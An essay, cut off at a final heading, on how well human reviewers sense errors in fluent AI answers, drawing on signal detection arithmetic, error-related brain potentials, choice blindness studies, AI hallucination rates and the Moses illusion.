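# How reliable human gut feelings of error are when reviewing fluent AI output

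## What a reviewer's sense of error is and how to measure it

People who use AI systems at work often have to decide whether to accept an answer, summary or analysis that the system wrote. Checking every statement against a source is slow, so many reviewers rely on a feeling, looking closer if something seems off and otherwise accepting the text. We call this feeling a gut error signal, meaning a quick bodily or felt response to something wrong that arises before the reviewer can say what is wrong. Its reliability depends on how often it occurs when the text contains a mistake and how often it occurs when the text doesn't.

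Suppose a reviewer at an educational publisher has to accept or reject an AI system's answer about the Suez Canal. The answer is four paragraphs long, reads well, and contains no hesitant wording. It explains who financed the canal and how much the route shortened the voyage from Europe to India. Its only error is the canal's opening date, which it gives as 1879 instead of 1869.

### Error blindness and noticing confusion

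On one view, a reviewer who believes the wrong year will feel no sign of the error. In *Being Wrong*, the journalist Kathryn Schulz (2010) calls this error blindness: holding a false belief feels the same as holding a true one. Discovering a mistake can be shocking, embarrassing or even funny, but those feelings come only with the discovery. Schulz compares a person who hasn't yet discovered a mistake to the coyote in the Road Runner cartoons, who has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down. She argues that recognising a belief as false means no longer holding it, so nobody can say "I am wrong" about a belief they still hold.

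Schulz concludes more from this argument than it proves. It shows that nobody can know a belief is false and still hold it, but leaves open whether someone can hold a false belief uneasily. Schulz grants earlier in the same chapter that doubt about the right answer sometimes plagues people. In a talk on the subject, quoted by the blog Franklin Matters (2011), she made the milder claim that "most of the time" people have no internal cue that they are wrong. That is a claim about frequency, which analyzing the word "belief" can't settle.

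The reviewer's position differs somewhat from the coyote's because the mistake about the canal starts out as the AI system's, and Schulz thinks people are very good at pointing out somebody else's mistakes. Once the reviewer accepts the year as true, it becomes their own false belief, and error blindness applies in full. So a gut error signal can help only before that, while the reviewer is still taking in the sentence.

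The opposing view is that people often sense that something is wrong before they can explain it, and that they should learn to notice the sensation. A well-known statement of it is *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and AI. He describes how someone in an online chatroom asked for advice on behalf of a friend who had sudden chest pains. The friend had called an ambulance, the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left, and the pains were getting worse. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who had read that ambulance crews in New York had to take every caller to hospital because the company risked a lawsuit otherwise. But he also remembered doctors staying calm about symptoms that had alarmed him, and being right, so he told the chatroom that if the paramedics saw no problem there probably wasn't one. The explanation felt "a little forced"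 to him. The person later said that the friend had made the whole thing up.

Yudkowsky concludes that he had everything he needed to reach the right answer, but noticed the problem and then ignored it. He calls it a design flaw in human thinking that the feeling comes as a quiet strain rather than an alarm siren. The essay advises readers to trust the feeling of confusion, and people often cite it for that, but its evidence is a single case in which the feeling didn't help him. Yudkowsky says he remembered the case imperfectly, and he chose it because the feeling turned out to be right.

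The story does show where such a feeling comes from. Yudkowsky was puzzled because he knew something about ambulances, and a reader who didn't know it would have found the story sad but ordinary. His knowledge served as a reference, meaning something the reviewer already knows or can see that a false statement could clash with. *Noticing the value of noticing confusion* (2021), a blog post, gives an everyday example. Someone gets up from the dinner table, and you assume they have gone for water, because that is nearly always why people get up. But their cup is still on their tray, and this is the reference that clashes with your assumption. If they had taken the cup with them to throw it away, you would have believed the same false story without feeling that anything was wrong.

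If an AI answer says the Suez Canal opened in 1879, a reviewer who remembers the correct date, 1869, can notice the conflict. A reviewer who has never heard of the canal might still notice a conflict if the answer also says that digging began in 1859 and took ten years. Without that sentence, the second reviewer has nothing to compare the date with, however attentive they are. Awkward prose might still put a reader on guard, since how easy text is to read or think through (its processing fluency) affects how true it seems, but an AI system writes a false date as smoothly as a true one. Whether a reviewer can sense an error therefore depends on what they know and what else is on the page as much as on the error itself, so it makes little sense to ask whether people can sense errors in general.

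### Four stages that the word "gut" blurs

When somebody says their gut told them an answer was wrong, they could mean several things. If the answer says the Suez Canal opened in 1879, for example, the reader's body may respond to the false year with a longer gaze, wider pupils and slightly sweaty palms. The reader may feel doubt, which experiments usually measure as lower confidence. They may report the problem by flagging the answer or saying that something is off. Or they may diagnose it by saying that the canal opened in 1869.

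Any of these can happen without the next. A reader can slow down at the false year and feel nothing unusual. Yudkowsky felt doubt and then reported the opposite. A reviewer can also flag the answer about the canal because the sentence about financing seems wrong, though it is correct. Most scoring schemes would count that flag as a success, but the reviewer might then change the financing sentence and leave the false year, 1879, in the published text. A reviewer can also reach the right diagnosis without any gut error signal, by looking the year up.

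Researchers use different instruments at each stage, and much of the disagreement about gut feelings comes from treating a result at one stage as if it held for another. Skin sensors and reading times measure the bodily response, confidence ratings measure felt doubt, and flags record what the reviewer reports. Only a written explanation shows whether the reviewer diagnosed the error correctly. Covert detection means noticing an error, or responding to it bodily, without reporting it. In choice blindness, people fail to report that an experimenter has switched their choice for the option they rejected, but that doesn't show whether they detected the switch covertly. Covert detection has little value to somebody running a review unless they can turn it into a flag, because errors that reviewers accept still get through.

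### What a flag tells you, and what silence tells you

Yudkowsky defines a person's strength as the ability to be more confused by fiction than by reality. Taken literally, this compares how often false statements confuse a person with how often true ones do. If the two rates are equal, being confused by a statement doesn't help the person tell whether it is true.

A reviewer can't get these numbers from memory. One reader commented beneath the essay that people remember the times they ignored a hunch that proved right and forget the hunches that proved wrong. People seem to remember plain mistakes no better. When Schulz told strangers what her book was about, some offered to be interviewed because they were wrong all the time, but when she asked for an example, they almost always couldn't think of one. The mistakes that matter most in a review are the ones the reviewer never noticed and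 so can't remember. To get the numbers, somebody has to give the reviewer answers whose correctness is already known and count the results.

The count gives a catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. To judge a particular answer from these rates, one also needs the base rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a reviewer who flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones will flag 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so 40% of the 150 flagged answers are wrong. The other 850 answers include the 40 errors that the reviewer missed, so 4.7% of the unflagged answers are wrong.

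Whether that is good depends on what you want from the reviewer. The flags help you choose which answers to recheck, since the 150 flagged answers contain 60 errors, while 150 answers picked at random would contain about 15. The reviewer's approval is less useful as a guarantee, because it only cuts the chance of error from 10% to just under 5%. The share of correct verdicts is a misleading score, because this reviewer judges 870 of the 1,000 answers correctly, while one who accepts everything without reading it gets 900 right.

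This calculation is easier to apply to other cases when written as odds. Before the review, the odds that an answer is wrong are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. An alarm multiplies them by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.60 / 0.10 = 6, which gives 6 to 9, or 40% as before. Silence multiplies them by the share of wrong answers that get through divided by the share of right answers that get through, 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44. This cuts the odds by a little more than half, a much smaller change than the sixfold increase from an alarm.

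Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists built up in the 1950s from work on radar, separates two reasons why a reviewer might have a low catch rate. Imagine that every answer produces some amount of doubt. Right answers produce varying amounts around a low average, and wrong answers vary around a higher one. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of doubt at which the reviewer decides to flag. If both sets of doubts follow bell curves of the same width, then

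d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the reviewer above this is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. Shown one wrong answer and one right one side by side, such a reviewer would pick out the wrong one about 86% of the time. A d′ of zero means guessing.

Two reviewers with the same d′ can produce very different reviews if one speaks up at a faint doubt and the other waits for a strong one. The table compares different reviewers on the same 1,000 answers with 100 errors.

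| Flags of wrong answers | Flags of right answers | d′ | Alarm multiplies odds by | Silence multiplies odds by | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 1.5 | 3.3 | 0.26 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 6 | 0.44 | 40% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 2% | 1.5 | 15 | 0.71 | 63% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.0 | 10 | 0.91 | 53% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.4 | 2 | 0.89 | 18% | 9.0% |

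The reviewers in the first three rows are equally able to tell wrong answers from right ones. When the one who flags only 30% of errors does flag an answer, the flag is well worth checking, but the answers that reviewer lets through have an error rate not much lower than the original set. Asking that reviewer to flag answers on weaker suspicion would help, though it would also lead to more needless rechecks. It would help the reviewer in the last row much less, because that reviewer can hardly tell wrong answers from right ones. There is some reason to expect reviewers to set the criterion too high. In a footnote, Yudkowsky quotes a summary of research on truth bias, the finding that people recognize true statements more reliably than lies, even in experiments that give them good reason not to assume honesty.

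I think the fourth row is the one to remember when a colleague describes their good instincts. This reviewer's hunches are right more than half the time, which must feel like a talent. But they miss nine in ten errors, and an answer that raised no hunch is wrong 9.2% of the time, compared with 10% for an answer that nobody has read.

When a reviewer senses no error, the odds that the answer is wrong can't fall below the original odds multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. Someone who catches 20% of errors misses 80%, so sensing nothing lowers the odds by at most a fifth. Avoiding false alarms can't improve on that limit, because a reviewer can't let through more than 100% of right answers. Sensing nothing is also the usual experience of reviewing, and happens 850 times in 1,000 in the worked example. Reviewers can't tell from it whether they catch 60% of errors or 10%.

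### How often current models guess

The base rate of errors matters as much as the reviewer does. If 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the reviewer in the worked example would flag 6 of them along with 99 correct answers, and might well stop taking the feeling seriously. If 300 were wrong, 72% of the flags would be correct, but 16% of the unflagged answers would still be wrong.

Current models still make many mistakes of the Suez kind, where the system lacks a fact and makes one up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on a wide range of topics. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. A rate of 50% means that half of those responses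 were wrong answers and half were refusals, not that half of all the model's answers were wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put the guessing rate at 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings. The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, again at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra also ranked second among all models for the share of questions it answered correctly. Answering many questions correctly and admitting ignorance are evidently separate skills, and a reviewer of such a model will find its guesses scattered among many correct answers.

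These figures give a base rate of error. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so about 5% of all its responses were wrong answers. The October article gives no accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5, but it gives a score of 48 on an index that, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right reproduces the scores of both Gemini models to within a point. If the index is calculated that way, Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong and declined the rest. Reviewers can easily spot refusals. Excluding them, about 7% of Carbon's answers and an estimated 21% of Opus's were wrong.

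These questions are hard, so everyday work should produce fewer errors. For the version of the test used for these figures, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models. The rate also doesn't measure tone, since a wrong answer counts as a guess whether the model sounded sure or hedged.

Still, suppose the reviewer from the worked example, with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, checked both models' answers to these questions. About 3% of Carbon's unflagged answers would be wrong, compared with about 11% of Opus's. Even without review, Carbon's error rate of 7% would be lower than Opus's after a fairly good reviewer had checked its answers. Carbon's rate is lower partly because it leaves more than a third of the questions unanswered, about twice the share that Opus declines, and somebody would still have to find those answers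 elsewhere.

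## What people detect of their own slips and switched choices

A reviewer may miss an error because nothing in them responds to it, or because something does but they don't report it. Studies of people's own slips, such as looking the wrong way or hitting the wrong key, help to tell these cases apart, because the experimenter knows exactly when the error happened and can measure what the brain and body do next. These studies are also the best evidence that people can register an error without being aware of it.

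### Brain responses to a person's own slips

When people make a slip in a fast task, scalp electrodes pick up two changes in voltage. The first, the error-related negativity, is a sharp dip over the front and middle of the head that peaks within about 100 milliseconds of the wrong action. The second, the error positivity, is a slower rise further back on the head, between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after the action. Researchers usually average many trials to see either one, because other brain activity hides them in a single trial.

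Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, tested whether these brain responses occur when people don't realise they have slipped. They used an eye-movement task because people often fail to notice their own errors in it. When a white circle flashed on one side of a screen, the fifteen students taking part had to look at the opposite side. Sudden flashes attract the eyes, so the students often glanced at the circle first. They pressed the space bar whenever they thought they had looked the wrong way.

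The students looked the wrong way on 18.6% of trials but reported only two in five of these errors. They corrected nearly all of the errors, and did so faster when they were unaware of them (after 200 milliseconds, compared with 314). The error-related negativity was about the same size whether or not they noticed the error, but the error positivity was much larger when they did. Students took longer over their next eye movement after an error they had reported, but not after one they hadn't.

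The brain responded to the error and the eyes corrected it, but the students didn't report it or slow down afterwards, which looks like a clear case of covert detection. However, they gave their verdict about a second after the circle appeared, so some may have been briefly aware of the error and then lost track of it, as Nieuwenhuis and colleagues acknowledge.

Later experiments disagree about the early response. Wessel, Danielmeier and Ullsperger (2011), in *Error Awareness Revisited*, ran the eye-movement task twice, with 17 people each time, and closely copied the original timing in the second experiment. In both experiments, the error-related negativity was smaller after errors that people didn't notice than after errors they did. In the first, the negativity after unnoticed errors was no larger than the dip that follows a correct eye movement. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-related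 negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, found no reliable difference in the negativity between noticed and unnoticed errors, but did find stronger brain rhythms at 4 to 8 cycles per second after noticed ones. So the brain may respond to a slip that the person doesn't notice, but researchers haven't settled whether it responds as strongly as it does to a noticed one.

Wessel and colleagues also measured heart rate and pupil size, which are closer to what people mean by a gut feeling. The heart slowed after errors that people noticed but not after errors they missed, and the pupils widened more after noticed errors. These responses might help make someone aware of an error, or they might occur because the person is already aware of it. Either way, the results give little support to the idea that the body reliably signals errors that people fail to notice.

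People can also be aware of an error without the early brain response. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025), participants pressed one of three keys to classify a letter with distracting letters on either side. They knew that the key for the distracting letters was always wrong. On a third of trials the middle letter was hidden, so they couldn't know the right answer, but they could still realise that they had pressed the key for the distracting letters. Of the 33 participants, 21 reported 82% of such errors, and the other 12 reported fewer than 40%. The brains of these 21 showed the error positivity but no measurable error-related negativity. Similarly, *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* found that people with damage to part of the frontal lobe had weaker early responses but could still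 report their errors.

Similarly, a reviewer can recognise that an answer is wrong without knowing enough to correct it. Someone who remembers that ships were using the Suez Canal in 1870 can tell that it didn't open in 1879, even if they don't know the right year.

### Slips and mistaken beliefs

The error-related negativity seems to depend on a comparison between what a person did and what they should have done, so the brain needs some record of both. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Scheffers and Coles in which people identified hard-to-see letters and then rated how sure they were of their answers. The negativity followed what people believed about their answers, whether or not they were correct. It was small when they gave a wrong answer but felt sure it was right, and large when they gave a right answer but felt sure it was wrong.

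This fits the argument about error blindness, that a false belief feels the same as a true one. It also fits the distinction psychologists draw between slips, where you know the right thing to do but do something else, and mistakes, where you do what you intended but intended the wrong thing. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the negativity follows slips but not mistakes.

Suppose a reviewer knows that the answer about the canal is wrong, but clicks "accept" when they meant to click "reject". That is a slip, and their brain may respond to it at once. If they instead click "accept" because they wrongly believe the canal opened in 1879, the click matches their intention, so there is no reason to expect an error signal. Reviewers let errors through mainly by making this second kind of mistake, which the experiments on slips don't cover.

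### Typists who took the blame for a computer's errors

In 2010 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump separated the errors people make from the errors they see. According to Discover's *If You Correct Typists' Mistakes While They Type, Do They Notice?*, they asked 22 good typists to type 600 words, which appeared on a screen one at a time. The typist's version appeared below each word, but the researchers secretly corrected some of the typists' errors and added errors to some correctly typed words.

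In Logan and Crump's study, typists slowed down after their own errors, even when the screen showed the word spelled correctly, but not after errors that the researchers had added. When they said whether they had made an error, though, they relied on the screen. They took credit for words the researchers had corrected and blame for errors the researchers had added. According to Memory Key's *Typing test reveals two processes in error detection*, Logan and Crump concluded that an inner process monitors the keystrokes and slows the fingers, while an outer process checks the screen and supports conscious reports.

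This is good evidence that behaviour can reflect an error that a person denies making. It is less encouraging for reviewers, because they didn't type any of the AI system's text. Errors in that text are most like the ones the researchers added, which didn't slow the typists' fingers. The typists could still see that those words were wrong, because the correct spelling was on the screen just above. A reviewer who reads that the canal opened in 1879 seldom has the correct date beside it.

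People show something like an error-related negativity when they watch another person make a slip, although it tends to be smaller and later than the response to their own slips. But the watcher usually knows which response the task called for and can see the other person do something else. Someone reading about the canal doesn't see anybody slip and has made no movement to compare the year with, so only a clash with a reference could set off a signal. Experiments on people's own slips can't settle whether it does, so researchers have to test that directly, for example by recording readers' brain responses to AI hallucinations.

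### Choice blindness

Choice blindness experiments are closer to reviewing, because someone else introduces the error. Participants can also check it against a good reference, the choice they made a few seconds earlier.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials they handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. The 118 people in the analysis reported only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time to choose between faces that looked quite different, people reported no more than 27%.

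The researchers then checked whether people had noticed switches without saying so. After the experiment, they asked increasingly specific questions, such as whether anything had seemed odd, and eventually explained the trick. People who now said they had noticed something could pick out the photographs they thought the researchers had switched. People detected no more than 26% of the switches, even counting every form of detection and including people who also picked out unswitched photographs. If the interview had stopped after the first question about anything odd, it would have added only one detection.

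Independent raters found that people's explanations of switched choices were as emotional, detailed and confident as their explanations of real ones. Some people mentioned features that only the switched photograph had, so they must have made up their reasons on the spot. Others described the face they had originally chosen. One person, looking at a photograph of a woman who wasn't smiling, said they had chosen her because she smiled. They gave the real reason for their original choice but didn't point out the switch.

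The researchers also described the experiment to people who had shown no sign of suspicion, without telling them that they had just taken part in it. Among those who had noticed none of the switches, 84% thought they would notice them in such an experiment. This suggests that reviewers may also overestimate how well they catch errors.

Unlike these participants, reviewers have been asked to look for errors. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches immediately if asked to detect them. The 13% figure therefore applies to people who have no reason to be suspicious, and may be more relevant to a reviewer who has come to trust an AI system than to one who is actively searching for errors.

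### The Tübingen pupil study

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argued in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many people in these experiments notice the switch but don't say so. To test this, they measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised, and asked them afterwards which choices had been switched.

In the first experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and chose the one in each pair that they thought had won a higher rating in a competition. On eight trials, the computer then showed them the other photograph as though they had chosen it. They looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice. Nobody told them to watch for switches or report them.

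People reported 185 of the 328 switches straight away, or 56%. After the researchers explained the switching, participants saw a sheet with all 30 pairs and marked the ones they thought were affected. They marked 115 of the 138 switches they had clearly failed to report, or 83%. The researchers left out five vague remarks that might have referred to a switch. Participants wrongly marked only about 3% of the other pairs, so they weren't just guessing.

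The 83% is not a reliable measure of what people noticed at the time, because they marked the sheet after learning about the trick. Someone who had noticed nothing could look at a pair, remember explaining one photograph, realise that they preferred the other, and work out that the computer must have switched them. Grassi and colleagues accept that this kind of reasoning, and how memorable the photographs were, may have affected the answers.

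Better evidence comes from what people said before they learned about the trick. When asked whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 mentioned the switches, four didn't, and seven had no recorded answer. So most people had noticed some of the switches, though they may not have noticed every one they later marked. In the 2005 experiment, by contrast, almost nobody mentioned switches when asked a similar question. People in Tübingen evidently often noticed switches without saying so, but this may not explain the original result.

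The pupil measurements included 35 of the participants. On average, pupils widened more when the computer showed the wrong photograph, whether or not the person reported it, and the researchers found no reliable difference between reported and unreported switches. Using pupil size to classify individual trials as switched or unswitched, they got only 65.5% right. They did no better than chance at telling which switches people had reported.

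The switches that people neither reported at the time nor marked later are the important cases for showing whether the body responds to an error the person never notices. Only 16 such trials, from 11 people, had usable pupil data. The pupils seemed to widen slightly, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Most of the widening on unreported switches came from switches that people could identify afterwards. The first experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about people who notice a switch and keep quiet, but very little about bodily responses without awareness.

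A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces, gave weaker results. People reported 110 of 184 switches at the time, or 60%, which is similar to the first experiment. But they later identified only 20 of the 68 that they hadn't reported, or 29%, and they wrongly marked about 9% of the unswitched pairs. Part of the problem was memory. People could later pick out only 53% of the switches they had reported aloud, so the later test will also miss many that they noticed silently.

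The pupil results from the second experiment are hard to interpret for the same reason. Pupils widened even on switches that people neither reported nor identified later, which could mean that people detected these switches without being aware of them. But some of them may have noticed the switch and forgotten which faces were involved. An earlier pupil study by Pärnamets and colleagues also found widening on unreported switches, and attributed it to mental effort by people unaware of the switch. Grassi and colleagues reply that the earlier study had no memory test, so it couldn't separate people who missed the switch from people who noticed it but didn't report it. Their own memory test helps separate these groups for colour photographs, but much less for faces.

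### Annotators who compared AI answers

A more recent experiment used text from AI systems. Companies often train these systems on human preferences, which they collect by asking annotators to read two answers and pick the better one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people on the online research platform Prolific to do this for 20 pairs of answers. For ten of the pairs, they also had to write a reason for their choice. On four of those ten, the page showed them the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected.

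Annotators pointed out only 18 of the 200 switches (9%), and 39 of the 50 annotators pointed out none. One annotator had preferred an answer explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which said Lucifer was a planet. The annotator praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Wu used language models to sort the explanations, without telling the models which switches people had detected, and then checked the results by hand. Besides the 18 explanations that mentioned a switch, 69 described the answer the annotator had originally chosen, 42 described the answer on the page, and 71 were too vague to match to either. Wu treats the 69 as evidence of implicit detection, meaning that the annotators detected the switch in some way but couldn't say so. A simpler possibility is that, because the new page appeared less than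 a second after the choice, annotators may have written down the reason they already had in mind without rereading the answer. In that case, they remembered their choice but never compared it with the page.

The experiment made the switches hard to notice in other ways too. The page showed only one answer, without a label, so annotators had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Many of their preferences also seem to have been weak, since they agreed with the preferences already recorded for these pairs only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Someone who barely prefers one answer has little reason to object when the other appears. Real annotation platforms often keep both answers in view, as Wu notes, so annotators there might do better.

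Some annotators noticed the switches without saying so at the time, but this was far less common than in Tübingen. Eleven annotators reported at least one switch during the task. Another nine reported none but described the switching in a questionnaire at the end. The remaining 30 gave no sign of noticing. Of the choice blindness experiments here, this one used the material closest to what reviewers of AI text see, and most people in it seem to have missed the switches altogether.

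The table puts the experiments side by side. The last column covers only the switches that people didn't report at the time.

| Experiment | Material | Switches | Reported at the time | Unreported switches identified afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces on cards | 354 | 13% | At most 15% |
| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Colour photographs on a screen | 328 | 56% | 83% |
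| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Faces on a screen | 184 | 60% | 29% |
| Wu | AI answers on a screen | 200 | 9% | Not tested for each switch |

Repetition accounts for part of the gap between the 2005 experiment and the Tübingen ones. The first Tübingen experiment had eight switches instead of three, and people became more likely to report a switch as the experiment went on. Only 10 of the 41 participants (24%) reported the first one. Once people have caught one error, they start to watch for more, so a high catch rate late in a test may not reflect how well they would do on an ordinary day.

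### Not noticing and not saying

The Tübingen participants gave ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. Among thirteen people who had reported some switches but not others, eleven thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven thought something had gone wrong with the computer or the experiment (they could give more than one reason). Of the ten people who never reported a switch, nine thought the switches were part of the experiment. One of the ten was visibly surprised by the first two switches and said they hadn't chosen that picture, but then explained the choice as if it were their own.

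Some participants waited until they were sure before reporting a switch. One spoke up only at the sixth switch, explaining that they had sometimes suspected one before but thought they might be wrong. People were also more likely to report a switch when they had felt confident about their original choice. In the first experiment, a financial incentive made no clear difference. The researchers told some participants that choosing the higher-rated photograph would improve their chances in a raffle, though everyone had the same chance. But both groups were already well motivated, and the raffle offered no reward for reporting a switch.

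A reviewer might reason in the same way. They might read that the Suez Canal opened in 1879, vaguely remember 1869, and assume that their memory is wrong, that the system had a better source, or that checking dates is somebody else's job. Yudkowsky did much the same when he felt that the story about the ambulance was forced and then explained the feeling away. None of these experiments measured how often professional reviewers do this. A reviewer whose job is to flag errors has more reason to speak up than a participant who thinks a strange picture is part of the test.

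In *Decision Processes in Human Performance Monitoring*, Steinhauser and Yeung describe error detection as a decision in which a person weighs the evidence of an error against an internal criterion. Reporting the error requires a second decision, about whether the doubt is worth mentioning. A person may need little evidence to feel doubt but much more to express it. Reviewers who don't notice errors need better references, such as sources to check against. If they notice errors but don't speak up, making doubts easy to report may be enough.

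The two failures look the same to an overseer, meaning anyone who relies on the reviewer's verdicts. Take the reviewer from the earlier example, who feels doubt about 60 of 100 wrong answers and 90 of 900 right ones. If they mention only half of their doubts, chosen at random, they flag 30 wrong answers and 45 right ones. The share of errors among the unflagged answers rises from 4.7% to 7.6%. The overseer's estimate of the reviewer's sensitivity, d′, falls from about 1.5 to 1.1, even though the reviewer notices as much as before. The overseer might mistake the reviewer's failure to report doubts for poor judgement.

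Wu makes a similar point about training AI systems. A company that collects preferences records which answer the annotator picked, not their pupil responses, so a wrong label stays in the data even if the annotator silently notices it. The damage can also be hard to detect later. When Wu reversed 10% of the preferences used to train a small model that predicts which answers people prefer, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed, its accuracy was still above 61%, although the gap between the scores it gave to better and worse answers had shrunk by more than half.

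Asking reviewers to explain their verdicts helps less than one might expect. In the 2005 experiment, people explained choices they hadn't made as confidently as choices they had, and Wu found that people's explanations of switches they hadn't detected did not differ in length or timing from their explanations of choices they had made. So an overseer would have to compare the explanation with the text. If a reviewer approves an answer because it "lists the steps clearly" and the answer contains no steps, the overseer knows something has gone wrong without the reviewer reporting it.

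An overseer who counts flags can also misjudge individual reviewers. In the first Tübingen experiment, the ten people who never reported a switch at the time later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight switches, about as many as the people who had reported one.

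## Checking facts: whether a false statement in fluent text feels wrong

A reviewer who reads that the Suez Canal opened in 1879 can sense the error only if the year conflicts with something else on the page or something they remember. Experiments on reading show that even people who know the correct fact often miss such an error, because readers use only part of what they know to make sense of a sentence.

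### Good-enough reading

In 2002, Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues proposed that people usually settle for a reading of a sentence that is good enough for the task, and fill in the rest from what normally happens. Linguists had traditionally assumed that readers work out the full structure of every sentence and arrive at one exact meaning. Many people who read "The dog was bitten by the man" think the dog did the biting. After reading "While Ana dressed the baby played in the crib", many believe that Ana dressed the baby, though the grammar only allows her to be dressing herself.

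In *Good enough processing*, Frances (2024) reviewed 21 experiments that tested the theory directly on healthy adults and found mixed support. In one experiment, people read the ambiguous sentence "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated" faster than versions that made clear who did the scratching, which suggests they never tried to decide. But researchers who modelled the same data concluded that readers rarely, if ever, leave such questions open.

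The theory also holds that people read more deeply when the task requires it. *Eye Movements on Semantic and Orthographic Anomalies While Skimming and Reading* (Montás, Eskenazi and Schotter, 2026) supports this for words that don't belong. People reading for comprehension were the most sensitive to such words, speed readers were less sensitive, and people scanning for the topic were the least. A reviewer who glances over an AI answer to check that it covers the right subjects is doing something close to scanning for the topic.

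### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say "two", even if they know it was Noah. Erickson and Mattson first described this Moses illusion in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, then asked them four such questions. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach's *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2021), participants answered as if the question were correct 52.3% of the time despite knowing the facts, so they caught at most 48% of the swaps. When people judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" true or false, the swap fooled them 26.5% of the time. Reviewing is more like judging statements than answering questions, so the lower figure is probably the fairer comparison, although these people were checking one sentence at a time.

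Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the swap but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. The illusion persisted when the researchers added an answer option for questions that couldn't be answered as worded and offered high rewards for correct answers.

People are more likely to miss a wrong word when it fits the theme of the question. Moses and Noah are both male leaders from the Bible, and people are much less likely to miss the swap if the question names Nixon instead. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates earlier experiments, including one in which Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Between 26% and 46% noticed the problem when it was a plane crash, depending on the wording, compared with between 73% and 93% when it was a bicycle crash. People know that survivors aren't buried, but a plane crash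 brings death and burial to mind so readily that the question seems to make sense.

The wrong date for the canal, 1879, is also plausible because it suits a story about steamships and nineteenth-century financiers. A reviewer would be far more likely to stop at 1979. In another experiment in Büttner's table, readers who had to underline false information found 80% of the false information in main clauses but only 69% of that in subordinate clauses. More readers may therefore miss the wrong date if an AI answer mentions it in passing, in a sentence mainly about who paid for the canal, than if the answer opens with it.

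People did even worse in a more recent study than in 1981. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, gave 100 people 20 trivia questions, half of them with a swapped word. People first had to answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left them little chance to think. They then answered the same question again with no time limit. They caught 20.4% of the swaps in their first answers and 35.9% in their final ones. On the undistorted questions, 92% of the final answers were correct, so few of the misses were due to ignorance. In a repeat with another 100 people, a four-second limit and a harder pattern, people caught 13.3% of the swaps in their first answers and 34.4% in their final ones.

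Expertise also helps, up to a point. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked graduate students in biology and history to watch for errors while answering questions from both fields. One question was in which US state the forty-niners had searched for oil, when they were looking for gold. The students missed fewer errors in their own field but still missed some, even when the wrong words were in bold and underlined. So they probably saw the wrong words but didn't check them against what they knew.

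Refreshing people's memory doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In experiments by Reder and Kusbit, also in Büttner's table, people memorised the relevant facts just before the test. This made them faster and more accurate at answering ordinary questions, but no better at spotting swaps in particular. Across two of these experiments, swaps fooled people 31% of the time when they had memorised the facts and 35% when they hadn't.

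### Two brain responses to words

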